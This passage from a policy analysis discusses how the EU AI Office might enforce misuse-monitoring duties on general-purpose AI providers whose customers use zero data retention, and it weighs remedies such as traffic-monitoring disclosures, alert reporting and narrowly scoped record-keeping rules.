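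Plain ZDR probably doesn't meet these conditions. A provider may be sure that someone is misusing its model, but it has no particular reason to suspect the insurer, and it deletes the prompts for the legitimate purpose of protecting the customer's confidentiality. A provider that receives "cyberattack, high" on 3 March and decides not to ask the insurer about it comes much closer to meeting them. The case is about American patent law and doesn't bind the AI Office, but it would be sensible for the EU to distinguish between having no information and declining to follow up a specific warning.

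The freight company would find it hard to complain about a provider that ignored its alerts. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the freight company can't use the channel for companies that build on a model either.

### What the regulator and the companies have indicated

The AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55 in its first information requests, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings, so they don't imply that anyone has broken the law.

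At the end of July, OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Its ZDR customers then had only checks on individual interactions, and it did not preview Private Safety Processing until about three weeks later. OpenAI therefore seems to have regarded plain ZDR as compatible with the Code at the time, though the AI Office is free to disagree.

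The first official answer may be an order to change something. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. An order to add cross-request monitoring for one model would show other providers the minimum required.

### Possible legal remedies

The simplest change would be to require providers to disclose how much of their traffic they can't monitor across requests. The AI Office could probably ask for this now, because a Model Report must already describe how the model has been used, the uncertainties about its use and the limits of its safeguards. The figure should count requests, not customers, since 3% of customers could send 40% of the traffic. Providers should report it for each model, and separate traffic whose records customers keep from traffic that gets only per-request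 checks.

Providers could also report how many alerts they sent and how many their customers confirmed, denied or never answered, which would not require any customer content. If a provider had sent 1,000 alerts and 400 had gone unanswered for a month, the AI Office would know that much of the monitoring was not working in practice. Regular reports would also reduce the advantage of not following up, because ignored alerts would still appear in the figures.

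A stronger remedy would tie record-keeping to a model's capabilities. Anthropic did this on its own with its rule for covered models, and lost customers partly because competitors didn't follow. The AI Office could issue guidance that applied to every signatory, since the Code requires them to interpret the safety chapter in line with such guidance. The guidance could let customers hold the records, which would address most of the objections Anthropic faced.

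Such a rule would have to be narrow to survive in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about everybody's communications for between six months and two years, partly because it covered people with no connection to crime. A duty to keep all prompts to all models would be very exposed to the same challenge, especially since it would also cover the content of communications, which the directive did not. A rule that made customers keep records for 30 days, and only for the few models that can help with serious attacks, would be easier to defend, although most of the people it covered would still be innocent.

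The AI Office could also be given access to customer-held records after a serious incident. Its current powers to request information about general-purpose models apply to the provider, which can't open the records. The new power in Article 75a to order companies to preserve data wouldn't normally cover the insurer either. Extending this preservation power to customers would be a modest first step, because an order on 12 March would have saved the records of the break-in without anyone reading them.

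Reading the stored copies is more intrusive, and the customers who value ZDR most would resist it. A bank's supervisor can already inspect the bank's messages, so it could inspect the AI records too and pass on only what concerns the model. Inspecting law firms' records would be much harder, because legal privilege exists partly to keep the state out of their files. If customers' staff can't read the stored copies directly, as Exame reported of Anthropic's system, an inspector would need both the customer's keys and the provider's software to open them.
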